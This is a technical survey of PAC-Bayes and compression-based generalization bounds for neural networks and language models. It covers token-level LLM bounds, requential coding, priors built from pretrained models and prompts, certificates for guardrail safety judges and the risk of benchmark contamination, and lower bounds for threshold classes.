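Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treat each document as one example so that the examples are independent. To limit the loss, they mix the model's prediction with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. With a 10% weight on the uniform part, the correct token always gets a probability of at least 1 in 502,570, so its loss is at most about 18.9 bits. They train GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, from scratch using a compressed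 set of parameters. The change to each selected weight matrix is a product of two thin matrices, whose entries can change only along random directions.

The resulting bound is 12.12 bits per token, against 15.62 for random guessing. A loss of 12.12 bits corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of 1 in 4,450. This was the first non-vacuous bound for a language model's training objective, but compression made the model much worse. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, compared with 4.35 for GPT-2 trained normally, and its output was often ungrammatical. The bound for the normally trained model was 70.76 bits.

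The code was still too long for the number of documents, so Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. Tokens are not independent, but for any preceding text, the difference between the loss on the next token and its expected loss given that text averages zero. Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's, applies to sums of such differences. Counting tokens raises the sample size to 9 billion for the web text used with GPT-2 and to 1.2 trillion for a larger collection.

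With so many examples, mild compression is enough. Lotfi and colleagues used gzip to compress versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 models that others had already rounded to about 2 bits per weight.

| Model | Bound, bits per token | Bound on the rate of wrong first guesses |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 58.3% |
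| Guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

*Results from Lotfi and colleagues (2024).*

Markov chains, which predict the next token from a fixed number of previous ones, provide a check on whether the bounds reflect more than simple word statistics. The best chain, which used one previous token, had a bound of 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for GPT-2 on the same text.

The token bound guarantees less than the document bound. It limits the average loss on new next tokens drawn after each context in the training text, so a model that did well after these contexts and badly after all others would satisfy it. Lotfi and colleagues respond that the next token is often hard to predict even in a known context, so memorising the training text isn't enough. They also report a 98% correlation between an estimate of this loss and GPT-2's accuracy on other tasks. This is weak evidence because they compare only GPT-2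 models of different sizes, and almost anything that improves with size would correlate with accuracy.

The guarantee also weakened as LLaMA 2 grew, because a model with ten times the weights has ten times the code length, while the amount of text stayed the same. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, instead assume that developers increase the training text in proportion to the model, at about 20 tokens per weight, which is roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing. They also prove a sharper inequality, in which the main term is proportional to the code length per token instead of its square root. At 4 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, the code length is 0.14 nats per token, and the sharper inequality reduces the main term from 2.8 nats to 1.5.

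For a 3-bit code, the whole margin is estimated at about 1.8 nats per token, compared with a training loss of about 2 and a guessing loss of 11. Across the Pythia family of open models, rounded to 4 bits, the bound improved as the models grew. This improvement came from a lower training loss and from smaller terms for the variability of the loss and the damage done by rounding. The two largest parts of the margin did not shrink, because they depend almost entirely on bits per weight and weights per token, which are the same at every size.

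### Do these bounds measure the network or the compressor?

Zhang and Louis make two criticisms of the 2022 bounds. The first is that the compressed network has a large training error, while the question to answer is why an ordinary network does well on new data despite fitting nearly all its training data. As they increased the number of training examples, the compressed network's training error rose until it followed its test error, and the training error made up most of the bound. The second criticism is that the KL term stayed almost flat as the sample grew, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. A measure of what the network learned should change with the amount and difficulty of the data.

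The published sizes and bounds are enough to check the first criticism, because a compressed network's training error can be calculated from its code length and its bound using the binary KL form.

| Dataset | Code length per image (nats) | Implied training error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.04 | 4% | 11.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.08 | 16% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 32% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.47 | 63% | 94.6% |
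| ImageNet | 0.21 | 74% | 94.1% |

*Calculated from the figures of Lotfi and colleagues (2022). The implied errors are approximate because the sizes are rounded.*

The criticism is too strong for MNIST, where about two thirds of the bound is margin, but it holds for the harder datasets. The ImageNet network misclassified about three quarters of its own training images, even though its code came close to the 30 KB that Zhou and colleagues had hoped for.

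The training error is high because the method chooses d to minimise the bound. A larger d would fit the data better, but the longer code would raise the bound by more than the better fit would lower it. The bound is valid for the compressed network, but it does not apply to the original, as Than and Phan (2025) note in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*.

The second criticism is only partly right. Once the experimenter fixes d and the number of values, the formula above nearly determines the code length, whatever the data, so we should expect a flat KL term. The code length then carries almost no information about what the network learned. But it does vary, from 0.4 KB for MNIST to 4.1 KB for CIFAR-100, when Lotfi and colleagues choose d separately for each dataset.

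At a fixed d, the difficulty of the data appears in the training error. The experiments with shuffled pixels and labels can be read the same way. The compression method was the same before and after shuffling, so the change in the bound must come from the data and from how well each architecture suits them. Code length and training error are informative mainly together, as a curve that gives the lowest training error each code length allows. If some model with a 1,000-byte code has a training error of 20%, the prior gives a probability of at least 2^(−8,000) to models with a training error of 20% or less. The curve therefore partly describes the distribution of training errors under the prior, and Picard-Weibel and colleagues proved that this distribution determines the best possible bound.

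The curve also depends on the compressor. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced the random directions with pruning, which deletes small weights, and kept the other steps, the CIFAR-10 bound rose from 58.2% to 100% and the MNIST bound from 11.6% to 47.9%. The effect of model size on the bound varies with the compressor as well. The 2022 method favoured small networks, although larger ones usually generalise better. The document bounds improved slightly with size, from 12.12 bits at 124 million weights to between 11.95 and 12.10 for larger models, while the LLaMA 2 bounds got worse. A loose bound may therefore mean only that nobody has found the right code, and a trend in the bounds may come from the compressor.

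The first criticism is much weaker for language models with rounded weights, because a model with a few bits per weight still writes good text. The second is stronger, because the code length is essentially the file size, and a model trained on random characters would have a file of about the same size.

### Coding the training instead of the weights

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from this weakness. Marc Finzi and Andrew Gordon Wilson worked on both this paper and the earlier bounds. The paper does not cite Zhang and Louis, but it similarly criticises codes for weights because the codes get longer as the model grows, whatever information the weights contain.

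Their alternative is to code the training process. If the sender and the receiver start from the same initial model and use the same training rule, the receiver can rebuild the final model from its training data. Sending real text would take far too many bits, however, since most of the information in a text is unpredictable detail that the model never retains. Qiu and colleagues therefore train a "student" on text that it generates itself, under the guidance of a "teacher" that learns from real data:

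1. The student generates a long list of candidate batches of text, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce.
2. The sender picks one candidate by a rule that makes it look like a random sample from the teacher.
3. The code records only the candidate's position in the list.
4. The sender and the receiver both train their copies of the student on that batch, and the process repeats.

Recording the position takes about KL(teacher||student) bits, plus a small overhead. When the two models agree, almost any candidate will do, so the position takes very few bits. The total code length is therefore roughly the sum of these KL divergences over training. The receiver never needs the teacher, so the teacher's settings add nothing to the code.

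Finding the right candidate would take time that grows exponentially with the KL divergence, so Qiu and colleagues never run the encoder. They draw the batches directly from the teacher and calculate how long the messages would be in total, which is enough because a bound requires only that the code exists. The actual length would vary randomly around this total. Their bounds ignore the variation, which they estimate at less than 1% for a model with 100 million weights.

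On two billion characters of web text, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the model grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. Guessing uniformly among the 96 characters gives 4.56. For models with up to a billion weights, trained on an amount of text suited to their size, the bounds were tighter than those from an ideal 4-bit rounding that did not hurt performance. Larger student models needed fewer bits than small ones to reach the same loss.

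These results partly answer both criticisms. The student's loss on real text stays close to the teacher's, so the bound no longer depends on a badly damaged model. The code length also depends on the data. After training on five billion tokens, it was short for random strings and trivially repeating ones, longer for images and longest for text. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the code kept growing. After about one pass, it grew faster than the training loss fell, so the bound started to rise, as one would expect when a model begins to memorise.

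The guarantee applies to the student, which learned from synthetic text, not to a model trained in the usual way. Qiu and colleagues use the ordinary model's test loss only as a target for comparison. The code's length can also overstate how much the student knows, because the code only grows during training and so still includes things the student learned early and has since forgotten.

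## Can a prior carry knowledge from other data?

A prior can depend on any data except the certification sample, which is the set of examples used to compute the bound's training error. An engineer can therefore build one from pretrained weights, earlier tasks or public text. Such priors give some of the tightest bounds for image classifiers and for language models that screen other models' output. The risk is that a large model saw the certification sample during pretraining, which outsiders can rarely check.

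### Starting from a pretrained model

The simplest way to use other data is to centre a Gaussian prior on pretrained weights instead of random ones. The KL term then depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights. In the earlier example with σ = 0.1, a distance of 10 gave a margin of 0.20. If pretraining reduces the distance to 1, the KL term is 50 nats and the margin is 0.022.

A compression prior also benefits from other data if the decoder already contains a model pretrained on that data, as in Lotfi and colleagues' bounds for pretrained networks.

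The certificate covers the whole fine-tuned model, but it doesn't show why pretraining worked. Without fine-tuning, the KL term is zero, and the bound amounts to little more than an ordinary test of the pretrained model.

### A language model as the prior over prompts

CLIP, an OpenAI model, turns images and text into vectors so that a picture and its caption get similar ones. To make a classifier, someone writes a prompt for each class, such as "This is a dog", and CLIP assigns each image to the class whose prompt has the most similar vector. CLIP's weights stay fixed, so the learner chooses only the prompts.

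*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model LLaMA-7B as a prior over prompts. The prior probability of a set of prompts is the probability that LLaMA gives to their text, and the KL term is minus the logarithm of that probability.

On ImageNet, a set of handwritten prompts had a training error of 24.3% and a test error of 25.6%. A uniform prior over token sequences gives a bound of 44.8%, and a language-model prior gives 31.9%. These figures imply that the KL term falls from about 108 nats per class to about 15. The bound is far closer to the test error than the bounds for the compressed ImageNet classifiers in the previous section, but CLIP had already learned a great deal about images from other data.

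Restricting the learner to prompts also helps keep the bound non-vacuous. With 20 training images per class from CIFAR-10, a greedy search found prompts with a test error of 13.8% and a bound of 63.4%. A linear classifier on top of CLIP's image vectors had a test error of only 3.8%, but its bound was vacuous.

The probability that a language model gives to a text depends on what comes before it. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, use this by placing a short description of the task in front of the prompt. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and a public dataset of online comments that people had labelled as hate speech or not. The prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" has a KL term of 39.6 nats without the description and 26.9 nats with it.

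They then searched for the prompt with the smallest bound and found "Is this hate speech?", at 17.4 nats. On a sample that the paper puts at 160 comments, this prompt had a training error of 13.1% and a bound of 46.8% at 90% confidence. Its test error was 11.2%. The binary KL form of the bound gives about 37% for the same figures. Searching for accuracy alone produced a much longer prompt, at 83.3 nats, with a test error of 14.1%. The description is part of the prior, so whoever writes it must not have studied the sample.

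### A prior learned from earlier tasks

In meta-learning, a learner uses several observed tasks to prepare for new ones. *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory* (Amit and Meir, 2017) applies PAC-Bayes theory to this setting by letting the learner learn the prior from the observed tasks. The learner starts with a hyper-prior, a distribution over priors that is fixed before it sees any task. After T tasks with n examples each, it chooses a hyper-posterior, also a distribution over priors. For each new task, it draws a prior from the hyper-posterior and then trains as usual. In an image network, the learned prior might hold the lower layers nearly fixed, because they detect features that all the tasks share, and leave the upper layers free to adapt.

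Let D be the KL divergence from the hyper-prior to the hyper-posterior, and let K_i be the average KL term for task i under a prior drawn from the hyper-posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all hyper-posteriors at once, the expected error on a new task from the same source is at most the average training error on the observed tasks plus

(average over i of √((D + K_i + ln(2Tn/δ)) / (2(n − 1)))) + √((D + ln(2T/δ)) / (2(T − 1))).

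The part averaged over tasks is the usual PAC-Bayes margin. The last term arises because the prior is learned from finitely many tasks, and more examples per task do not reduce it. With δ = 0.05 and D = 0, it is 0.58 for 10 tasks, 0.20 for 100 and 0.07 for 1,000. With D = 50 nats, it is 0.54 for 100 tasks and 0.17 for 1,000. A later bound, in *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms* (2024), reduces the penalty for moving the hyper-posterior away from the hyper-prior by dividing the KL divergence between them by the total number of examples in all tasks.

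The last term is needed only for a guarantee about unseen tasks. To certify a model on one new task, the engineer can treat the learned prior as an ordinary prior, because the earlier tasks' data are independent of the new sample. The same holds in reinforcement learning. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026) note in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* that a prior can draw on earlier tasks or earlier records of an agent's behaviour.

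### Certificates for models that judge safety

Developers increasingly use language models to judge whether another model's output is safe. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) compute certificates for such judges. They start with five guardrail models, which classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, and adapt each to the safety rules of a particular benchmark. The five are Meta's Llama Guard 3 with 1 or 8 billion weights and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion.

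Their compression prior puts the frozen guardrail model in the decoder, where it adds no bits. The code records only the adaptor, a set of trained numbers that modify the frozen weights. The standard kind of adaptor, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. On BeaverTails, the largest benchmark, the LoRA adaptor takes between 0.8 and 28 million bits, and all its certificates are vacuous.

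In the smallest adaptors, the decoder computes a fixed direction of change for each weight matrix from the frozen weights and a random seed. Training only decides how far to move along that direction, and all the matrices in a layer can share that one number. The larger Llama Guard has 32 layers, so its adaptor can consist of 32 numbers, which take 64 bits after rounding to 2 bits each. The decoder also needs a 16-bit scale to turn the rounded numbers back into weights. A separate scale for each layer would bring the total to 576 bits, but Lamb and colleagues use one scale for all layers, which reduces it to 80. Each layer then moves one step forwards, one step backwards or not at all, and the step size is the same in every layer.

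For small samples, this determines whether the bound is useful. With 792 examples and a training error of 16%, the binary KL form limits the true error to 65% for a 576-bit code and 34% for an 80-bit code.

| Benchmark | Examples | Test error, LoRA | Test error, one-scale adaptor | Certificate, one-scale adaptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
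| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

*Results from Lamb and colleagues at 95% confidence. The ranges cover the five base models, after rounding. Every LoRA certificate is 100%.*

On BeaverTails, the one-scale adaptors' test error is 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than LoRA's, and most of this loss comes from training so few numbers, not from rounding them. Lamb and colleagues also certify the judges' stated probabilities, using the squared error. Code length and certificate ranked the adaptor types in the same order in 39 of the 40 combinations of model, benchmark and loss.

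Lamb and colleagues conclude that the size of the adaptation matters more than the size of the base model. On BeaverTails, the certificate was 17.4% for the smallest Qwen3Guard and 16.9% for the largest, which has 13 times as many weights. Their conclusion is partly true by construction, since a frozen model adds no bits however large it is. The experiments also show that a few dozen numbers, or somewhat more, can adapt these models without ruining them. The choice of base model still affects the training error, and the smaller Llama Guard has a certificate of 22.6%.

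The main attraction is that the same examples can be used for both training and certification, but holding some back is a strong alternative. Lamb and colleagues find that a held-out bound is tighter than theirs once it uses about 10% of the examples on the two small benchmarks and 1% on Aegis. A held-out test can also certify the more accurate LoRA judge. If a LoRA adaptor trained on 90% of the Egida examples misjudged 10% of the other 79, its true error would be at most about 20%, compared with 36% for the best certificate in the table.

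The certificates also assume that the examples are independent draws. The smaller version of the dataset in *BeaverTails* (2023) has about 30,000 pairs but only 7,700 distinct questions, each with several answers from Alpaca-7B, and answers to the same question are not independent. This probably has little effect on the bound for an 80-bit code. Even if the data amounted to only 28,000 independent examples, roughly the number of prompts in the source collection, the margin at a training error of 16% would be about 2.5 points instead of 0.8. A judge for any other model's answers would need a new certificate.

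### If the base model has already seen the sample

The whole decoder, including the frozen base model, must be independent of the certification sample. Suppose a guardrail model had memorised the labels of all 300,567 BeaverTails examples. It would need no adaptor and would have zero training error, so the binary KL form would give a bound of about 0.003% on its true error, whatever that error was. This is the same problem as with the coin-flip memoriser, except that the memorised table is now in the decoder.

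Much milder contamination can matter when the margin is small. If the base model had memorised one BeaverTails example in twenty and had a true error of 16%, the training error would be about 0.8 points too low, which is roughly the whole margin for an 80-bit code. On Egida, the margin is around 20 points, so the same amount of memorisation would probably do no visible harm, although the certificate would still be unproven.

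Lamb and colleagues state this condition but report no check of it. They write only that they "are not aware" of the benchmarks being in the base models' training data.

For BeaverTails and Aegis, the certification sample is the published training split. Developers have less reason to keep this split out of their training data than to keep out a test split, because it is meant for training.

The data sources also overlap. According to *Llama Guard* (2023), Meta trained the first version on opening prompts from a dataset that Anthropic collected to provoke harmful answers. BeaverTails takes prompts from the same dataset. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of guardrail models, lists Anthropic's data among the training sources for Llama Guard 3 as well. The answers came from different models, and no source shows that Llama Guard's training data and BeaverTails share particular prompts. But the theorem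 also requires independence from the inputs, so shared prompts alone would break the condition.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen team, 2025) describes 1.19 million training examples, some labelled by people and some synthetic, without naming the source datasets. The team also tested its models on BeaverTails, OpenAI Moderation and Aegis. If those scores influenced any design decision, the model depends on the benchmarks even if it was never trained on them.

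Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. They cannot verify that CLIP was not trained on the images used to choose the prompts, because OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. If it was, they note, their bounds may not be formally valid. They cite an analysis by CLIP's developers, which found that overlap with evaluation datasets had only a small effect on accuracy, but this doesn't establish that CLIP is independent of those images. The language model that supplies the prior probabilities must also be independent of them.

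### What a check can show

The most direct check is to search the base model's training data for the certification examples, which usually only the developer can do. A match proves contamination, and the engineer can drop the affected examples and compute the bound on the rest. With an 80-bit code, discarding 90% of BeaverTails would still leave a margin of about 2.4 points. But the remaining examples may differ in kind from the discarded ones, in which case the certificate covers only examples like those that remain.

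Finding no match is weaker evidence than finding one, because a search for exact text could miss material derived from a benchmark. The Qwen team generated new prompts from seed examples and translated its data into 15 more languages.

Outsiders can instead test whether the model completes the benchmark's examples word for word, or gives them higher probabilities than similar examples written later. Either result suggests that the model has seen the examples, but finding neither shows little, since training on an example can change a model's weights without making it able to recite the example.

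Comparing the certificate with a test error is also inconclusive. In all of Lamb and colleagues' results, the test error is below the certificate, but most test examples come from the same public datasets as the certification samples. And a loose bound can stay above the test error even when its conditions fail.

Dates give stronger evidence, because a model cannot have trained on examples that people wrote and labelled after its training ended. Egida appeared in 2025 and Llama Guard 3 in 2024, so those base models are unlikely to have trained on Egida's labels, though they may have trained on prompts that its creators took from older collections. The certificates for that pairing are 38.2% and 39.5%, among the loosest in the table.

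An engineer can ensure that the examples are newer than the base model by labelling new prompts and answers after its release, then using them both to train the adaptor and to compute the certificate. The labelling is affordable because 792 examples are enough for a non-vacuous bound, and the engineer doesn't need to search the base model's training data for overlap.

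## Are there problems for which every data-independent prior fails?

Yes, even for a problem as simple as finding the point on a line where the labels change from "no" to "yes". A few dozen examples are enough to learn this point roughly, however finely the line is divided. Yet for every learning algorithm there is a data distribution on which the KL term is arbitrarily large, whichever prior we choose. This is a weakness of the bound, and it matters only when the line is divided extremely finely. The problem disappears if the prior may depend on a pool that mixes the training examples with an equal number of fresh ones.

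### A class that is easy to learn

A threshold classifier outputs "no" up to some point k and "yes" beyond it. Suppose one true threshold labels all the examples, and the learner picks any threshold that makes no errors on n training examples. The chosen threshold's true error can exceed ε only if no training example fell in the region of probability ε just below the true threshold, or none fell in the one just above it. Each of these happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. With 10,000 examples, the true error is at most 0.04% at 95% confidence, even if there are infinitely many thresholds.

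Classical learning theory explains this with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. A threshold can give a single point either label, but it can never label the left of two points "yes" and the right one "no". Thresholds therefore have VC dimension 1, and the number of examples needed depends on that dimension, not on the number of models.

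### Why a fixed prior cannot cover the line

When a line is divided into M intervals, every prior over threshold classifiers gives at least one interval probability 1/M or less. If all the data fall inside that interval, half on each side of the true threshold, then every threshold outside it gives all the examples the same label and is wrong on half of them. A posterior that fits the data perfectly must therefore put all its probability inside the interval, which makes the KL term at least ln M.

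If the line contains infinitely many points, M can be as large as we like. If the data were spread evenly over a known interval, a list of evenly spaced thresholds like Catoni's would include a good one. But for any list fixed in advance, some distributions concentrate the examples in a region too small for the list to include a good threshold.

This argument works only against a prior fixed before the data distribution is chosen. A distribution-dependent prior can be chosen to suit that distribution, so ruling it out takes a different argument.

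### The theorem of Livni and Moran

Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, prove that distribution-dependent priors fail too. Take thresholds on the whole numbers, any sample size n and any number K, however large. Then for every learning algorithm that turns n examples into a posterior Q, there is a data distribution, labelled without error by some threshold, such that for every prior P, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample,

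KL(Q||P) > K or R(Q) > 1/4.

The algorithm comes first, then the distribution, then the prior, so we may choose the prior knowing the other two. The algorithm may be randomised, and its models need not be thresholds.

A learner that picks any threshold without training errors needs fewer than 50 examples to get its true error below 25% on 99% of samples. For such a learner, the theorem implies that on at least 5% of samples the posterior is accurate but the KL term exceeds K. Good certificates are still possible on the other samples, but the average KL term is unbounded.

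### How the proof works

No-free-lunch theorems typically use one distribution that defeats every algorithm. That cannot work here, because a learner that knows the distribution of inputs can use a list like Catoni's, with a KL term of about ln(1/ε) for a true error of ε. Livni and Moran therefore construct a separate distribution for each algorithm:

1. Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics, finds regular patterns inside any large enough structure. Here it yields a large set of points on which the algorithm's predictions depend almost entirely on the order of the examples and their labels, and hardly at all on their actual values.
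2. The inputs are uniform draws from this set, and the true threshold is in the middle.
3. On this set, the probability of answering "yes" at a new point depends only on how many training examples lie below it. An accurate posterior must mostly answer "no" at the low end and "yes" at the high end, so this probability has to jump by at least about 1/n at some training example.
4. Now move that example and keep the others fixed. It can lie anywhere between its two neighbours, and the jump moves with it. Each position gives a different posterior, and one prior cannot be close to all of them. For at least a quarter of the positions, the KL term is at least about the logarithm of their number divided by n².

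Livni and Moran adapt a 2019 proof by Noga Alon and colleagues that no differentially private algorithm can learn thresholds on an infinite line. One bad sample was enough for that proof because privacy must hold for every sample. Since a PAC-Bayes bound may fail on a few samples, Livni and Moran had to show that bad samples are common.

### How fine must the line be?

For a line of N points, the theorem's lower bound on the KL term grows very slowly with N. With n training examples, the bound is the logarithm of N taken n times in a row, divided by a large number that grows with n. Even with two examples, the bound exceeds 1 only if ln ln N is more than about 2.6 × 10^11. The number of digits in N would then itself have more than a hundred billion digits.

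Livni and Moran call this dependence on the size of the line perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. They leave open whether a sample that grows like log* N could give a useful bound, where log* N is the number of times one must take the logarithm, starting from N, to reach 1 or less. In base 2, log* N is 5 for N = 2^64.

On a computer that stores inputs as 64-bit numbers, even a fixed uniform prior works. The KL term is at most ln(2^64) = 44.4 nats, so with 10,000 examples and no training errors, the binary KL form of the bound limits the true error to 0.5%.

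A distribution-dependent prior does better. Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, centre it on the true threshold. To see why this helps, let the learner draw uniformly from the g thresholds that fit the sample, and let the prior give each threshold a weight proportional to 1/(1 + its distance from the true one). The true threshold is one of the g, so each of the others is at most g − 1 steps away and has a weight of at least 1/g. The posterior also gives each of them probability 1/g, so g cancels and only the prior's normalising constant remains:

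KL(Q||P) ≤ ln(1 + 2 ln(N + 1)).

For N = 2^64 this is 4.5 nats. With 10,000 examples, N would need roughly 10^3,000 digits before the bound became vacuous.

No prior improves much on this rate for learners that are proper, meaning that they return a model from the class, and consistent, meaning that they make no training errors. Bassily and colleagues prove that for each such learner of thresholds, some distribution makes the mutual information between sample and model at least about ln ln N/n². The oracle prior has the smallest average KL term of any prior, and that average equals this mutual information, so the same lower bound applies to every prior.

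Ido Nachum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff then removed the factor n² and extended the result to larger VC dimensions. *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2021) states their result as follows. For every d and every n ≥ 2d², there is a class of VC dimension d on a finite set of inputs such that, for every proper, consistent learner, there is a data distribution under which the mutual information between the training sample and the learner's output is at least about d·ln ln(number of inputs/d).

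These lower bounds are worst cases, and most members of a class don't cause the problem. *Average-Case Information Complexity of Learning* (Nachum and Yehudayoff, 2019) shows that every class of VC dimension d has a proper learner whose output reveals only about d bits about its sample for most of the models that could be the true one. The lower bounds depend on choosing the true threshold and the input distribution to be hard for the given learner, and there is no particular reason to expect real problems to match the learner in this way.

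### Which classes have a good prior?

For data distributions on which some model in the class makes no errors, there is an exact description of the classes that PAC-Bayes bounds can handle. In *The Bayesian Stability Zoo*, Moran, Schefler and Shafer (2023) ask which classes have a learner that, for every such distribution, is accurate and has a KL term that grows more slowly than the sample size. They separate priors that depend only on the class and the learner from priors that may also depend on the data distribution.

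A fixed prior works exactly when there is a distribution over models, which may depend on the sample size n, such that a random draw has probability at least 1/q(n) of fitting any sample of size n that some model in the class fits. Here q is a polynomial. The learner can then keep drawing until a model fits, as in the bound for random neural networks, and the KL term is about ln q(n). The classes with such a distribution are also the ones that can be learned under pure differential privacy, the ε-based definition used earlier.

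Thresholds on the real line fail this test, but linear classifiers pass it if a gap of fixed width separates the two labels. For example, suppose the inputs are one-dimensional, lie between 0 and 1, and never come within 0.01 of the true threshold. Then one of about 50 evenly spaced thresholds classifies every input correctly, and a uniform prior over them gives a KL term of about 3.9 nats (ln 50).

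For classes that fail the test, even a learner that does only slightly better than guessing has no good fixed prior. Moran and colleagues prove that any learner that does slightly better than guessing on samples of some fixed size, with a bounded average KL term, can be used to build an accurate learner whose KL term grows only logarithmically. Classes that fail the test have no such accurate learner.

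When the prior may depend on the data distribution, the condition is a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner when examples arrive one at a time and some model in the class labels them all correctly. With thresholds, the opponent can keep asking about the middle of the remaining interval and call every answer wrong. This forces 64 mistakes on a line of 2^64 points and infinitely many on the real line. The same condition determines which classes can be learned under approximate differential privacy, which allows a small probability of a larger privacy leak.

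### A prior that depends on a pooled sample

Finite VC dimension is enough if the prior may depend on the examples in a limited way. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, imagine a second sample of n examples from the same distribution, the "ghost sample", and pair each training example with a ghost example. The prior may depend on all 2n examples but must not change if the two examples in any pair are swapped. The paper calls such a prior almost exchangeable, a term from Jean-Yves Audibert's 2004 thesis.

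This restores the step in the proof that normally fails when the prior depends on the data. With the n pairs held fixed, a fair coin flip for each pair determines which member goes into the training sample. The coin flips are then the only source of randomness, and the prior does not depend on them, so the proof can exchange the average over coin flips with the average over models.

A learner that chooses the smallest threshold with the lowest training error places it at a position determined by one training example, so the pool of 2n examples leaves only about 2n candidates. A uniform prior over these gives a KL term of at most ln(2n), or 9.9 nats for 10,000 training examples, however finely the line is divided. For a class of VC dimension d, the 2n examples allow at most about (2n)^d different labellings, and Grünwald and colleagues prove that some learner that minimises training error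 has a KL term of at most d·ln(2n).

| Prior for thresholds | May depend on | KL limit, 2^64 points | KL limit, 2^10,000 points | Infinite line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | the class | 44.4 | 6,931 | no limit |
| Centred on the true threshold | the data distribution | 4.5 | 9.5 | no limit |
| Uniform over candidates from the pool | 2n examples, roles hidden | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

*Limits in nats for 10,000 examples. Each row uses a learner suited to the prior.*

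The pool contains information that a fixed prior lacks about where the inputs lie and how finely a model must distinguish them. It also contains the exact position of the training example next to the learned threshold, which the data distribution does not determine. The KL term therefore reflects only the choice of one candidate out of about 2n, not the description of its position.

The formal bound averages the KL term over ghost samples, and that term is at most d·ln(2n) for every ghost sample, so nobody has to collect one. A similar argument covers any learner whose final model depends on only k of its training examples. The prior spreads its probability over all sets of k examples in the pool, so the KL term is at most k·ln(2n).

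With the best possible pooled prior, the average KL term is the conditional mutual information (CMI), which measures how much information the trained model contains about which member of each pair was in the training sample. It is at most n·ln 2, because only n coin flips decide membership. The coin-flip memoriser reaches this maximum, so its bound is vacuous, as it should be. Haghifam and colleagues quote the result that a learner with no training errors has an average true error of at most CMI/(n·ln 2). A CMI of 9.9 nats with 10,000 examples gives a bound of 0.14%.

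Haghifam and colleagues also apply this to the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible gap. When a perfect linear separation exists in d dimensions, its average error is at most 2(d + 1)/n. This bound is 0.22% for ten dimensions and 10,000 examples, and it is within a constant factor of the best possible. But they find classes of finite VC dimension for which no proper learner's CMI is bounded by a function of the VC dimension alone.

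The guarantee at a stated confidence level is much weaker in practice. The high-probability bound of Grünwald and colleagues includes the term 24·ln(1/δ)/(c√n), where c is a constant of at most 0.14. At 95% confidence, this term alone exceeds 100% until the sample reaches about 270,000 examples. They aimed to improve the rate at which the bound shrinks as n grows. When the labels contain random errors, the standard bound's margin for thresholds shrinks like √(KL/n), while the KL-dependent part of theirs shrinks like (ln n)/n.

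Such priors predate the problem they solved. According to Grünwald and colleagues, Audibert and Catoni had both already used them, and Alquier points to a data-dependent prior that Catoni used to bring the VC dimension into a PAC-Bayes bound.

### Estimating an average in many dimensions

Pooling doesn't solve every problem. Suppose each example z is a list of D coin flips, recorded as +1/√D or −1/√D, and each coin has its own unknown bias. The learner chooses a vector w of length at most 1, and its loss is the squared distance between w and z. The best w is the true mean of z, and the average of the n examples has an expected excess loss of at most 1/n, whatever D is.

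Livni (2023) proves in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* that mutual information cannot explain this success. For every algorithm that comes within about 1/n of the lowest training loss, some choice of biases makes the mutual information at least D/n, up to logarithmic factors. The resulting bound on the gap between training and true loss is then at least about √D/n. With 1,000 examples and a million coins, the bound is around 1, which is useless, although the average of the examples has an excess loss of at most 0.001. Adding noise to the output does not help, because enough noise to hide the sample would also ruin the estimate.

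The problem is easiest to see when the coins are fair. The inner product of the average with one of its own training examples is then about 1/n, and with a new example about zero, each with a random error of about 1/√(nD). For 1,000 examples and a million coins, the difference is 0.001 and the error about 0.00003, so the inner product is enough to tell which examples are in the average. A learner that always returned zero would avoid this, but would fail when the coins are biased.

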